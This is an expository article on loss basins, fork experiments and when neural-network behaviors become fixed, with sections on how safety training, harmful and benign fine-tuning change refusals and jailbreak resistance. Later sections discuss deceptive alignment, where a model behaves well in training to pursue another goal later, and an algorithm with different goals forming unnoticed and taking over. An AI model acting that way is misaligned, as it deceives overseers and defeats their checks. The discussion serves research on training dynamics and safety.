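As a increased from 0 to 1, the model's treatment of unsafe inputs changed, while its accuracy on safe inputs stayed about the same. With the simplest method of safety training, increasing a beyond 1 made the model more resistant to jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get around refusals. It didn't increase resistance with the two stronger methods.

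Jain and colleagues also blended models that had received different kinds of safety training. Accuracy on safe inputs again held steady along the line between two models, while the success rate of jailbreaks fell gradually as the blend approached the safer model. They conclude that these models lie in the same loss basin, which is plausible, although their plots show accuracy rather than loss.

Their analysis of the weights suggests why the change could be so selective. Safety training mostly altered how the network processed unsafe inputs and had almost no effect on how it processed safe ones. This resembles the constructed example of a unit that switches on only for rare inputs. The alteration also had little effect on successful jailbreaks, because they produced internal activations similar to those of safe inputs.

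Chen and colleagues ran a similar test on the language model Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it for ten steps on harmful requests, then moved the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. The model's safety score collapsed quickly, while its scores for general knowledge, mathematics and coding held up. Performance worsened sooner when they moved the weights toward a version fine-tuned on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, than when they moved them in random directions. Moving toward the developer's long-context version reduced performance about as little as moving in a random direction.

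| Direction of movement | Ordinary performance | Safety behavior | Loss barrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues: from before to after safety training | Accuracy on safe inputs about steady | More refusals of unsafe inputs | Not reported |
| Jain and colleagues: between two safety-trained models | Accuracy on safe inputs about steady | Jailbreak success falls gradually toward the safer model | Not reported |
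| Chen and colleagues: toward a model trained on harmful requests | General, math and coding scores hold up | Safety score collapses | Not reported |

Chen and colleagues also rescaled each direction to a standard length, so their plots aren't limited to the segment between the two models. *Locking Down the Finetuned LLMs Safety* (2024) tracks how a model's internal "safety directions" change as an aligned Llama model is blended with a fine-tuned version. A smooth curve on that measure isn't evidence about loss or refusals.

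Even if we measure loss carefully, whether a model has left its basin can depend on the dataset. Suppose a model stops refusing harmful requests without getting worse at anything else. If the dataset contains only ordinary text, the model may never leave its basin. If we add harmful requests, with refusals as the correct answers, the changed model has a higher loss. There may still be no barrier, as in the robot's two-feature model, but the changed model has left its basin because it is no longer in a region of low loss.

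### What is a "safety basin"?

The term "safety basin" might seem to settle the matter, but it refers to something else. Peng and colleagues introduced it in 2024 for the region around an aligned model in which small changes to the weights leave the model safe. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, formalize the idea. Let S be the share of harmful requests that a model answers, so lower is safer, and let d₁ and d₂ be two directions in weight space. The safety basin contains the changes, up to some maximum size, for which

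S(θ + αd₁ + βd₂) ≤ a chosen threshold.

A loss basin, in the sense used here, depends on the loss along lines between trained networks, while a safety basin depends on a safety score in chosen directions around one network. Neither has to contain the other. A model that refused every request, even for a recipe, would be in the safety basin but would have a very high loss on ordinary conversations. A model that answered every request might have low loss on them and be far outside the safety basin.

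Chen and colleagues measured such regions for several abilities. They added increasing amounts of random noise to all the weights of Qwen2.5-7B, measuring the noise by the typical change to a single weight. The safety score stayed perfect up to 0.001, and the math score stayed at 0.84 up to 0.0015. The coding score fell from 0.88 to 0.80 at 0.003 and to zero at 0.006. Larger models could withstand more noise. The 32-billion-weight version's region was nearly twice as wide as the 7-billion-weight version's, while the smallest version hardly had a flat region.

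The flat bottom of these regions depends on how answers are scored. Each answer counts as right or wrong, or safe or unsafe, so the score can stay constant while the model becomes less confident. When the researchers used a probability-based measure, like training loss, the curve was smooth and had no flat bottom. They argue that thresholds alone don't explain the flat regions, because the model's wording often changed inside them while its final answers stayed correct.

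They also derived a limit on how much any fine-tuning can reduce such a score. Suppose we add random noise of typical size σ to each weight, and the noisy copies of the original model have an average score of p. If fine-tuning moves the weights a total distance r, the average score of noisy copies of the fine-tuned model is at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This is a real guarantee, but a very weak one. With their example values of p = 0.9 and σ = 0.003, the guaranteed score drops to 0.5 when r is only about 0.004. Random noise of the same typical size moves a model with 7 billion weights by about

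0.003 × √7,000,000,000 ≈ 250.

So the guarantee weakens to nothing within less than one sixty-thousandth of the distance the noise covers. Chen and colleagues describe the guarantee as loose and rely more on experiments for their practical case. In a small language model, training with noise in the weights widened the flat region and reduced how much ability the model lost in later fine-tuning.

### Narrow in some directions

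Adding random noise to a model's weights is a poor way to predict the effects of fine-tuning, because training doesn't move weights at random. Yang and colleagues found that the safety basin is much narrower in some directions than in others. They calculated an "alignment direction" by subtracting the weights of an unaligned base model from those of its aligned version. The model stayed safe when its weights moved far in this direction, but became unsafe after a small move in the direction taken by fine-tuning on harmful data.

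They conclude that moving at right angles to the alignment direction damages safety, but their own measurements suggest that only some directions at right angles do. The harmful direction was almost exactly at right angles to the alignment direction, with a cosine of about 0.0006 (zero would be exact). Random directions were also within half a degree of a right angle, with a cosine of about 0.0085, and the original safety-basin result was that models can move some way in random directions and stay safe.

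Yang and colleagues then added a penalty to fine-tuning that discourages movement away from the alignment direction. In one test, they trained a Llama model on 1,000 examples, a fifth of which were harmful. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model gave unsafe answers to 46.8% of harmful requests, compared with 6.0% with the penalty. Task accuracy was nearly the same, at 83.8% without the penalty and 82.8% with it. Whatever makes the penalty work, two models trained from the same start on the same data can perform a task about equally well but differ greatly in safety.

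### How harmless fine-tuning can erode safety

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also make a model less safe. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless datasets, such as general instructions and math problems, to produce 138 versions. In 84 of them, the share of harmful requests the model complied with rose by at least ten percentage points.

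When the researchers trained the same model on the same dataset with three random seeds, compliance usually varied by about 5 points, but in one case by 26. As in fork experiments, the copies started from identical weights, but the researchers compared refusals and internal activations and did not measure the loss barriers between the copies.

Cao and colleagues also tested whether the fine-tuned models still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones internally. They trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the network's activations, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the last word of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests as well as before in all 138 models. Just before the model began its answer, the median separation was 38% of its original size in models that refused less and 87% in the others. The activations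 still contained the information that a request was harmful, but it led to refusal less reliably. The researchers caution that a probe shows what information the activations contain, not whether the model uses it.

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, offer a mathematical explanation of how harmless training can have this effect. They assume that the model starts out perfectly aligned, in the sense that the probability of each answer exactly matches an ideal. Any change can then only make alignment worse. For a small change Δθ in the weights, the damage is approximately

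D = ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ,

where the matrix F measures how strongly the probabilities of the model's answers respond to movement in each direction. Real models are not perfectly aligned, but Springer and colleagues say that their main results also hold under weaker conditions near the starting point.

The argument needs three more conditions:

- Alignment is sensitive to movement in only a few directions, and very sensitive in those.
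- Fine-tuning at first moves the weights almost entirely in other directions.
- As the weights move, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss turns toward the sensitive directions.

A model with two weights shows how these combine. Let u be a weight that matters for the new task and s a weight that matters for safety, both starting at 0. Near the start, suppose the fine-tuning loss and the safety damage are

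L = −u + cus and D = ½λs².

The first step of gradient descent changes only u, because changing s makes no difference to L while u is zero. Once u has grown, though, lowering s also reduces the loss. After a short training time t, u is about t and s is about −ct²/2. The damage is therefore

D ≈ λc²t⁴/8.

With c = 1 and λ = 100, the damage is 0.00125 at t = 0.1 and 0.02 at t = 0.2, so doubling the training time multiplies the damage by 16. This is the fourth-power law that Springer and colleagues derive for early training. It could explain why safety seems to hold for a while and then fail suddenly, and why a defense that only blocks the sensitive directions at the start may not be enough.

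This explanation doesn't require the model to leave its basin. In the two-weight example at t = 0.2, the fine-tuning loss has fallen by 0.204, and the excess loss halfway along the straight line from the start is only 0.001. The safety damage increases along the line and has no barrier, because it is a convex function of s.

Springer and colleagues call the loss of alignment inevitable under their conditions, but a given model and task might not meet those conditions. In the example, s never changes if c is zero. The result also applies only near the starting point, where the approximations hold.

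Their main experiments test parts of the theory, but not the fourth-power law. Estimates of F showed a few very sensitive directions. They then calculated how far fine-tuning had moved each model in those directions. When they trained all the weights, this overlap was mostly higher for datasets that damaged safety, though not for one of them. With LoRA, it didn't clearly track the damage. Calculating the overlap requires the fine-tuned weights, so researchers can do it before testing a model's safety but not before fine-tuning.

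The damage also varied a lot between models. Training all the weights on 100 math problems raised a small Qwen model's harmfulness score from 1.24 to 3.42 on a scale from 1 to 5, but raised a small Llama model's score only from 1.11 to 1.38. After LoRA training on the same problems, the Llama model scored 1.10, so its safety hadn't measurably changed.

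## When does behavior become fixed, compared with the basin?

In image classifiers, the basin a network will end up in usually becomes fixed early, often within the first few percent of training. Some behaviors can still change long after the basin is fixed, while others come out the same in every run, regardless of basin. The evidence about basins comes from fork experiments, which copy a partly trained network and train the copies separately. These experiments could also show when a behavior becomes fixed, if researchers tested the copies for that behavior.

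### How a fork experiment works

A fork experiment measures how much the randomness of the remaining training still matters at some step k:

1. Train a network from random starting weights for k steps. This partly trained network is the parent.
2. Make two or more copies of it.
3. Finish training the copies, called children, with the same settings but different randomness, usually a different order of examples and different random distortions of the images.
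4. Measure the barrier between the finished children, or any other difference of interest.

If the children end up in different basins, the randomness after step k must be responsible, because nothing else differed. If they reliably end up in the same basin, the basin was already fixed by step k. Repeating the experiment with different values of k shows roughly when the basin became fixed.

Frankle and colleagues did this with five image classifiers, using three sets of starting weights for each. The table shows the earliest fork after which the children shared a basin, judged by error on test images.

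| Network | Dataset | Children share a basin after | Test error at that point | Final test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST (handwritten digits) | The start | Untrained | 1.7% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% of training | 20% | 6.3% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% | 25% | 8.3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% | 33% | 22% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% | 55% | 24% |

When two copies of a network split at the very start of training, error along the straight line between the trained copies in weight space rose to the level of random guessing for every network except LeNet, the smallest.

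Children that fork later also have less time to move apart, which could explain the result even if the parent had not changed. To test this, Frankle and colleagues repeated the experiment on VGG-16 and ResNet-20, but restarted the learning rate schedule at the fork and trained every child for the full length. The barriers were indistinguishable from those in the original experiment, so the result depended on the parent's state at the fork rather than on the training time left.

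A network can still have a lot to learn after its basin is fixed. At the point shown in the table, ResNet-20 was still misclassifying at least one in six test images that it later corrected. Its weights were also closer to their starting values than to their final ones, and the distance between its children at the end of training was more than half the distance a network travels during all of training.

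The parent is not yet inside the basin at that point, since its loss is still high. Yunis notes that the straight line from an early checkpoint to the finished network can cross a large rise in loss. Yunis also used two simple measures of local convexity to examine the loss surface around the parent, and found nothing special at the time when its children begin to share a basin. So, with these measures at least, one has to train the children to find out whether the parent's basin is fixed.

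### Do the children still differ once they share a basin?

In an appendix, Frankle and colleagues also counted the test images that two children classified differently. For full-sized networks, this number stayed about the same whether the children forked before or after the basin was fixed. It fell only for the latest forks in some versions of ResNet-20, and the fall was gradual.

The result was different after the researchers removed most of ResNet-20's weights. Children of this pruned network disagreed on about 1,100 of the 10,000 test images if they forked at the start, and on about 350 if they forked late enough to share a basin. Part of the drop came from higher accuracy, because networks that make fewer mistakes have fewer chances to disagree. But the largest number of disagreements possible given their error rates fell only from 2,200 to 1,700, so the children of the later fork also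 behaved more alike.

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, made this adjustment for accuracy part of the measure. (This is a later study than the comparison of ensembles by Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan.) They divided the share of test images on which two children disagreed by the share expected if the children made their mistakes independently. For error rates p and q and K classes, the expected share is

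Z = p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) + pq(K − 2)/(K − 1).

The first two terms cover images that only one child gets wrong, and the last covers images that both get wrong in different ways. With ten classes and error rates of 10%, Z is about 0.19. If the children actually disagree on 9.5% of images, the distance between them is about 0.5. A distance of 1 means their errors are unrelated, and 0 means they always agree.

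For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the barrier between children fell to about zero if they forked after two or three of the 200 passes through the data. The distance between their functions was smaller than between those of children in different basins, but still far from negligible. To rule out the effects of a falling learning rate, the researchers also trained networks at a constant rate for long enough that the distances settled. Their descriptions of the results differ slightly. In one place they report that the distance levels off after an early fork time, and in another that it keeps shrinking as the fork gets later. Under both descriptions, children that shared a basin still gave different answers.

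It isn't clear why Fort and colleagues found that the functions grew closer as the barrier fell, while Frankle and colleagues saw no relationship in full-sized networks. The adjustment for accuracy can't fully explain the difference, because children of the same kind of network finish with similar error rates no matter when they fork.

Fort and colleagues also measured how long a network keeps learning useful features. They trained a network normally, then replaced it with a linear approximation that could adjust its outputs but not develop new features. Switching after three or four passes through the data gave about a third of the error of switching at the start. To match normal training, they had to wait until pass 30 to 90, or 15% to 45% of the way through. The basin was fixed by pass 3, so the network learned much of what it needed for good performance after that point.

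### Changing a single weight

In an ordinary fork experiment, the children receive different randomness at every step after the fork. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, removed all of this randomness. They trained two copies on the same batches in the same order, with computation set up so that untouched copies would finish identical. Then, at a chosen step, they made one small change to one copy's weights.

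For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a change about 0.01% as large as the starting weights was enough to produce a large barrier if made at the start of training. Changing one weight by a tiny amount had the same effect. That change was smaller than hardware rounding differences, so two runs with the same seed could end up in different basins unless the researchers also control the hardware.

This sensitivity fades quickly. The same small changes produced much lower barriers when made just 0.5% of the way through training. After the halfway point, only a change about 10% as large as the starting weights still produced a barrier. Whether a basin is "fixed" therefore depends on the size of the disturbance, since a network that stays in its basin despite random batches can still leave it after a larger change.

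Longer warm-up (raising the learning rate more gradually at the start of training) and a wider, shallower network both reduced the barriers, but even together they didn't remove the barriers for changes made at the start.

#### Loss, weights and representations

Kwok and colleagues describe all their measures as ways to evaluate functional similarity, but they measure different things:

- The distance between the two networks concerns their weights.
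- The barrier concerns loss, both before and after neuron matching.
- A measure called angular CKA concerns representations. It compares how two networks' last hidden blocks respond to the same 1,000 inputs, and is low if inputs that look similar to one network also look similar to the other.

None of them is a score on a diagnostic set.

In ResNets and in BERT models fine-tuned on two language tasks, pairs of models with higher loss barriers between them also tended to have more different representations. But even pairs with no barrier had somewhat different representations.

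Barriers and weight distance were closely related in ResNets but hardly related in most of the fine-tuned BERT models. On some tasks, two BERT copies could be far apart without a barrier or close together with one. The relationship was clearer in OLMo-1B, a small language model, so the difference isn't simply between image models and language models.

Neuron matching didn't lower the ResNet barriers at all. Kwok and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks had learned different functions. Matching can fail for other reasons, but their argument is somewhat convincing because the same method usually lowers the barriers between independently trained networks at least a little.

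Averaging the two copies' outputs gives the most direct evidence about behavior, because it helps only if the copies make different mistakes. Averaging helped more when the copies' representations were further apart in ResNets, but not in image transformers.

#### More pretraining can make fine-tuning less stable

Kwok and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 networks on one set of images and fine-tuned them on another. As one might expect, networks with more pretraining were harder to push into another basin. With full pretraining, small changes at the start of fine-tuning left almost no barrier between the changed and unchanged networks.

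Language models didn't follow this pattern consistently. The researchers fine-tuned BERT from checkpoints taken after 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. On two of the five tasks, the barriers were largest for the checkpoint with the most pretraining. They saw a similar loss of stability in OLMo-1B when they fine-tuned it on math problems. The cause is unknown, though they suggest that a model may become brittle when it fits its pretraining data too closely. A less stable model can still be more capable. On one of the two tasks, judging whether a sentence answers a question, the most pretrained BERT checkpoint reached 91% accuracy after fine-tuning, compared with 84% for the least pretrained.

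For a language model, "early in training" can mean early in each stage. Pretraining can determine one basin, and the first steps of fine-tuning can still determine which of several other basins the model ends up in.

### Measuring commitment

The same design can measure when a behavior becomes fixed. Fork several parents at step k, finish training several children of each, and give every child a score on a diagnostic set. For the warehouse robot, the score could be the share of test buildings in which it heads for the charging station when the red door is somewhere else. Then compute

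C(k) = 1 − (variance among children of one parent) / (total variance across parents and children),

averaging the variance among siblings over all the parents. C is the share of the variation in final behavior that knowing the parent accounts for.

Suppose the total variance of the robots' scores is 0.04, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. With a fork 5% of the way through training, the variance among siblings is 0.03, so

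C = 1 − 0.03/0.04 = 0.25.

Most of the variation still depends on what happens after the fork. With a fork at 40%, the variance among siblings is 0.004, so

C = 1 − 0.004/0.04 = 0.90.

The behavior is now largely committed, although siblings still differ by about 6 percentage points.

If all children follow the same training schedule as an ordinary run, the total variance shouldn't depend on when they forked, because every child has been through one complete run. The variance among siblings can only fall on average as k increases, because they share more of their history. C therefore rises from C(0), the share of the variance that the starting weights account for, to 1 at the last step, when siblings are identical. Since C reaches 1 for every behavior that varies at all, the useful result is how early it becomes high. If C seems to fall as the fork gets later, the experiment probably used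 too few networks.

#### What can distort the measure

Variance is hard to estimate from a few networks. With three parents, as in Frankle and colleagues' experiments, the usual 95% confidence interval for the variance between parents runs from about a quarter of the estimate to about 40 times the estimate. Three parents are enough to detect the barrier falling from guessing level to zero, but not to distinguish a C of 0.6 from a C of 0.8.

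A test with few prompts also makes behavior look less committed than it is. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so two siblings with identical tendencies will get slightly different scores. With an average score near one half and 50 prompts for each child, this randomness raises both variances by up to about 0.004. In the later fork above, C would then be 0.82 instead of 0.90. With 1,000 prompts for each child, it would be about 0.90.

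C also means little when nearly all the children behave the same way, because it's then a ratio of two tiny numbers. Researchers should report the variances as well. An average over parents can also hide differences between them. For example, one parent's children might all head for the charger while another's are evenly split.

The choice of pretrained parent also matters. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, used a similar design to study 32 cognitive biases, such as changing an answer because a question mentions an irrelevant number. They fine-tuned two pretrained language models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction datasets, with three seeds per combination. The fine-tuned models' patterns of bias grouped better by pretrained parent than by instruction dataset, and changing the seed added a little variation.

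This suggests that pretraining had largely settled the overall pattern. But the two parents differed in architecture and pretraining data, which increases the total variance and therefore raises C. A value of C from this experiment wouldn't be comparable with one from parents that differ only in their seeds.

The experiment also suggests that a behavior can be partly determined before it appears. One of OLMo's scores for belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, was 0.00 before fine-tuning and 0.53 after its original fine-tuning (on a scale from −1 to 1). Testing only the parent would have missed this, but training children from it shows which behaviors it is disposed to develop, at least with that kind of fine-tuning.

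### Why behaviors settle at different times

A behavior can settle only after the training examples that shape it have had their effect, and some of those examples are much rarer than others. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. The models first became more alike, then sharply diverged, and then all but the smaller ones slowly became more alike again. Larger models did this faster. The models agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent words, and on function words such as "the" and "of," than on rare words and content words.

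These were separate runs, not forks, so they don't give a value of C. They do show that some of a network's outputs can be fixed while others still depend on the seed, and that runs can agree at one stage and disagree later. Agreement between half-trained networks therefore doesn't prove that their behavior is fixed.

#### A behavior that settles after the basin

The robot's two-feature model, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has only one basin, so the basin is fixed before training starts, but the robot's behavior can remain undetermined.

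Suppose now that one training building in 10,000 has the station one step to the right and the door one step to the left. The robot's output there is d = w₁ − w₂, and the correct output is 1. Ordinary buildings never change d. With a learning rate of 0.1, each visit to an unusual building closes 40% of the gap between d and 1. If every run starts at d = 0, then after m such visits

d = 1 − 0.6ᵐ.

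A run of 20,000 randomly drawn buildings includes two unusual ones on average, but some runs have none and others have five. A network trained on none finishes at d = 0 and doesn't move in the unusual building, while one trained on five finishes at d = 0.92 and goes most of the way to the charger. The total variance of the final d is about 0.076. For children that fork halfway through training, the variance among siblings averages about 0.041, so C is about 0.46. The behavior is less than half committed at that point, although the basin was certain from the start.

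Large networks could do the same with any behavior that depends on a few rare examples. Fort and colleagues' results show that ordinary answers can also change somewhat after the basin is fixed.

#### A behavior that settles before the basin

A behavior can also be fixed before the basin is, if every basin that training might reach leads to the same answers. For example, Konda's elliptic-curve networks nearly always agreed despite the large barriers between them, so the seed had little effect on those answers given the data and training method. C would be unreliable here because the total variance is so small, but the low variance itself shows that the behavior was fixed from the start.

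Starting weights can also fix a behavior, but how much depends on the rest of the training method. Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, trained a nine-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With plain gradient descent and a low learning rate, every version classified more than 99.5% of the training images correctly. Accuracy on test images ranged from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 hardly changed this gap.

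The gap disappeared, and accuracy was 94.2%, with a well-tuned standard method that used a higher learning rate, momentum, weight decay (a steady pull on the weights toward zero) and randomly altered images. So a behavior that largely depends on the starting weights under one training method may not depend on them at all under another. Das and colleagues measured only average accuracy and varied only the size of the starting weights, so other effects of the starting weights could last longer.

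For the same reason, a high C applies only to the kind of training the children received. The BERT copies that seemed to become trapped in a cluster all went through the same fine-tuning procedure. New data or a higher learning rate could make a behavior depend on the seed again.

### How many prompts does a rare behavior need?

For rare behaviors, the number of test prompts can matter more than the number of networks. If a behavior never appears in n independent trials, its rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For example, a model that does something on 0.1% of prompts has about a 5% chance of never doing it in 3,000 trials.

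If every child scores zero, both variances are zero and C is undefined, so we can't infer anything about commitment from the scores. The children's true rates could still differ fivefold, such as 0.01% and 0.05%, and the test would probably not detect the difference.

Comparing siblings takes many more prompts. A child with a true rate of 0.1% will show the behavior three times in 3,000 prompts on average, but one or five times would be unremarkable, so two children with identical tendencies could look very different. A researcher would need about 23,500 prompts per child to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between rates of 0.1% and 0.2% at the usual 5% significance level. With five parents and five children per parent, that comes to nearly 600,000 answers for a single fork time.

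The prompts also have to be independent and resemble the situations of interest. Three thousand rewordings of one request give much less information than 3,000 different requests, and a model that misbehaves only in response to a particular phrase will show no misbehavior if no prompt contains that phrase. Prompts chosen to elicit the behavior can greatly reduce the number needed. If the behavior appears on 20% of these prompts instead of 0.1%, a few hundred for each child are enough to detect a difference of ten percentage points. But the result covers only the situations the researchers thought to include.

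## Does an early basin mean that goals are fixed early?

No. A network can settle into a basin early while its goals are still open, and early training can also fix its behavior for reasons unrelated to the basin. The argument that links the two goes like this:

1. A training run settles into its final basin early.
2. All the networks in a basin run the same algorithm, or at least generalize in the same way.
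3. A network's goals are part of its algorithm, or of how it generalizes.
4. Therefore, the network's goals are fixed early.

Writers on AI safety have discussed these steps separately, usually with more caution than the list suggests. The claim that networks settle into a basin early has the best support. Image classifiers often do so within the first few percent of training, although a language model can settle again at the start of fine-tuning. The steps from basins to algorithms and from algorithms to goals have much weaker support.

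### The case from path dependence

*Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (Hebbar and Hubinger, 2022) defines path dependence as how sensitive a model's behavior is to the details of its training. If path dependence is strong, circuits (groups of connected units that do a particular job) that form early survive to the end of training, and a model's properties halfway through training predict those of the finished model. The paper also describes the case where models fall into a few stable clusters. A training run would enter one cluster early. The effect of a small change to its weights would fade as training continued, but a large enough change would move it permanently to another cluster.

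This is close to the basin picture, except that it groups models by what they do or how they do it, not by loss. It would make early safety checks more useful. Suppose the models in one cluster are deceptively aligned, meaning that they behave well in training only because this helps them pursue some other goal later. A developer who detected deceptive alignment halfway through training could expect the finished model to have the same problem, and would have time to intervene.

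Hebbar and Hubinger also describe the opposite possibility, that a circuit that develops late could wipe out the earlier ones, along with any safety properties that depended on them. They are "mostly agnostic" about which possibility is right.

*How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the transcript of a talk Hubinger gave the same year, lists evidence for both strong and weak path dependence. Fine-tuned copies of BERT can generalize very differently, and reinforcement learning runs with identical settings can succeed or fail, which suggests strong path dependence. Grokking, in which a network finds an exact algorithm long after memorizing its training data, suggests weak path dependence, because the outcome does not seem to depend on what came before. Hubinger leaned "a little bit" toward weak path dependence but took both possibilities seriously.

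In a 2023 forum post, Kirk connected this debate to basins. The post draws partly on model souping, or averaging the weights of several fine-tuned copies of a model, which works only if the averages also have low loss. Kirk reasoned that if fine-tuning always produces linearly connected copies, then fine-tuning is roughly path independent, because connected copies seem to use similar mechanisms. Fine-tuned copies of BERT are often disconnected, while souping works for RoBERTa, which had more pretraining. The largest language models of the time saw most of their data only once, so Kirk expected them to behave like BERT, with different seeds giving models that generalize differently. Kirk called the argument speculative and said the post took about two hours to write.

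The evidence for this is mixed. RoBERTa copies can have barriers as large as those between BERT copies, and more pretraining sometimes raised BERT's barriers. The lack of a barrier also doesn't guarantee similar mechanisms, as the robot's two-feature model shows.

The strongest argument that goals are fixed early may not depend on basins. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post expects most of the path dependence that matters for safety to come from models that influence their own training data, as happens in reinforcement learning. For example, a robot that always heads for red doors might rarely explore the parts of a building where it would learn that the charger is somewhere else, so its early habit could persist even without a loss barrier.

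### Two algorithms in one descent

Samin (2023), in *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms*, uses grokking to argue against the idea that each basin holds one algorithm. The argument relies on an experiment in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, where Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113, so sums wrap around at 113 as hours do at 12. The transformer trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and soon got all of these right. It did badly on the other pairs until about epoch 10,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), when its accuracy on them rose to nearly 100%.

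The researchers worked out the final algorithm from the weights. The network turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs a and b, it scores each possible answer c by adding up terms of the form

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113)

for five values of k. If c is correct, a + b − c is a multiple of 113, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine is 1. For a wrong answer the cosines partly cancel.

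Knowing the five values of k, they could go back to earlier checkpoints and measure how well the network did with only those terms, or without them. Training had three phases:

- Up to epoch 1,400, the network memorized the training pairs and made no use of the five terms.
- From epoch 1,400 to 9,400, the circuit for the general algorithm grew, while training loss and test loss both stayed flat.
- From epoch 9,400 to 14,000, weight decay removed the memorizing parts, and test loss suddenly dropped.

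Samin argues that the network builds the memorizing and general algorithms at the same time, while descending a single visible basin. The shape of that basin mostly reflects the algorithm that currently determines the output, so it gives no sign of the other one. Many people instead imagine that the network finishes memorizing, then wanders around the bottom of the memorizing basin until it stumbles on a way out. Samin says the general algorithm starts forming approximately at the start of training. Nanda and colleagues' phases put the start later, at about a tenth of the way to epoch 14,000, but even then the algorithm grows for 8,000 epochs before it shows up in the test loss.

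Samin's tentative lesson for alignment is that a network may not stay in the basin of a well-behaved algorithm, even if developers shape training to make that basin the largest. An algorithm with different goals could build up unnoticed and take over if it eventually achieved a lower loss.

A second algorithm that has started to form doesn't always take over. In *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) repeated the addition task modulo 97, training on half of the pairs. They changed only the split, always keeping (a, b) and (b, a) on the same side. Across ten random seeds, accuracy on the held-out pairs stayed low, even though the weights showed a weak version of the pattern that normally accompanies the general algorithm.

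### Is the dispute about the word or the facts?

One commenter replied to Samin that a basin is a region in which every network implements the same algorithm, with the same intermediate steps. Each new piece of circuitry therefore puts the network in a new basin, and a network that groks passes through dozens of them. It reaches the basin of the general algorithm only when grokking finishes.

This is mainly a disagreement about the word, since both sides accept the three phases. But the choice of definition decides which premise of the argument fails:

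| What "basin" means | Does a run reach its final basin early? | Do its networks generalize alike? |
|---|---|---|
| Networks with no barrier on the straight line between them (the meaning used here) | Often, in image classifiers | Not necessarily |
| Networks joined by any low-loss path, including curved ones | Usually, since such paths join most good networks | Not necessarily |
| Networks that implement the same algorithm | Not in grokking | Yes, at least where the algorithm determines the answer |

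The argument that an early basin means early goals seems convincing only if "basin" changes meaning partway through. Fork experiments show that networks settle early into a basin in the straight-line sense, but it is safe to say that a basin has one algorithm only in the commenter's sense.

Other disagreements are factual, such as whether a network has to get over an obstacle to grok. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) describes grokking as an escape from a metastable state, one that lasts for a while but isn't permanent. During the plateau, the loss surface curves more and more steeply in directions at right angles to the network's path. Tian and colleagues instead describe a network that moves within the region where loss on the training pairs is low until it reaches the part where loss on the held-out pairs is also low.

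Nanda and colleagues' results support part of the second account. Training loss stayed flat while the general circuit formed, so the network moved from a memorizing solution to a generalizing one along a low-loss path. That path may be curved, though, so the two solutions may not share a basin in the straight-line sense. Blending the weights from epochs 1,400 and 14,000 and measuring the training loss would show whether they do.

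Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, say that a network moves from a memorizing basin to a generalizing one. They tell basins apart by a number λ, which describes how much of the nearby weight space has almost the lowest loss. The volume with loss within ε of the minimum is roughly proportional to

ε^λ,

so a smaller λ means that more settings of the weights work nearly as well. In their experiments with small networks, changes in λ tracked the start of generalization. But a change in λ doesn't show that the network crossed a barrier.

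λ also can't always separate different ways of generalizing. In the robot's two-feature model, the loss in ordinary buildings is proportional to (w₁ + w₂ − 1)². It is below ε in a strip whose width is proportional to √ε, so λ is ½ at every solution, whether the robot heads for the station or the door.

Samin also asks whether large models behave like the small ones that grok. The network that learned addition has roughly 225,000 weights and trained on about 3,800 examples, or about 60 weights per example. A language model with about a billion weights may train on trillions of words, so it has far less room to memorize everything and also learn a second method. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes grokking as the gradual growth of a generalizing circuit that competes with a memorizing one, but the detailed evidence comes from small networks on artificial tasks.

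### The robot's two features during training

The robot has two weights, w₁ for the station and w₂ for the door. In ordinary buildings, gradient descent moves their sum toward 1 but never changes their difference. The robot's behavior can therefore depend on its starting weights even though there is only one basin.

The table shows two runs with a learning rate of 0.1 and the station one step away. Run A starts with weights (0.6, 0) and run B with (0, 0.6). In the input (1, −1), the station is one step to the right and the door is one step to the left.

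| Steps | Training loss in both runs | Run A: weights | Run A: output for (1, −1) | Run B: weights | Run B: output for (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.16 | (0.60, 0.00) | 0.6 | (0.00, 0.60) | −0.6 |
| 1 | 0.058 | (0.68, 0.08) | 0.6 | (0.08, 0.68) | −0.6 |
| 2 | 0.021 | (0.73, 0.13) | 0.6 | (0.13, 0.73) | −0.6 |
| 10 | 0.000006 | (0.80, 0.20) | 0.6 | (0.20, 0.80) | −0.6 |

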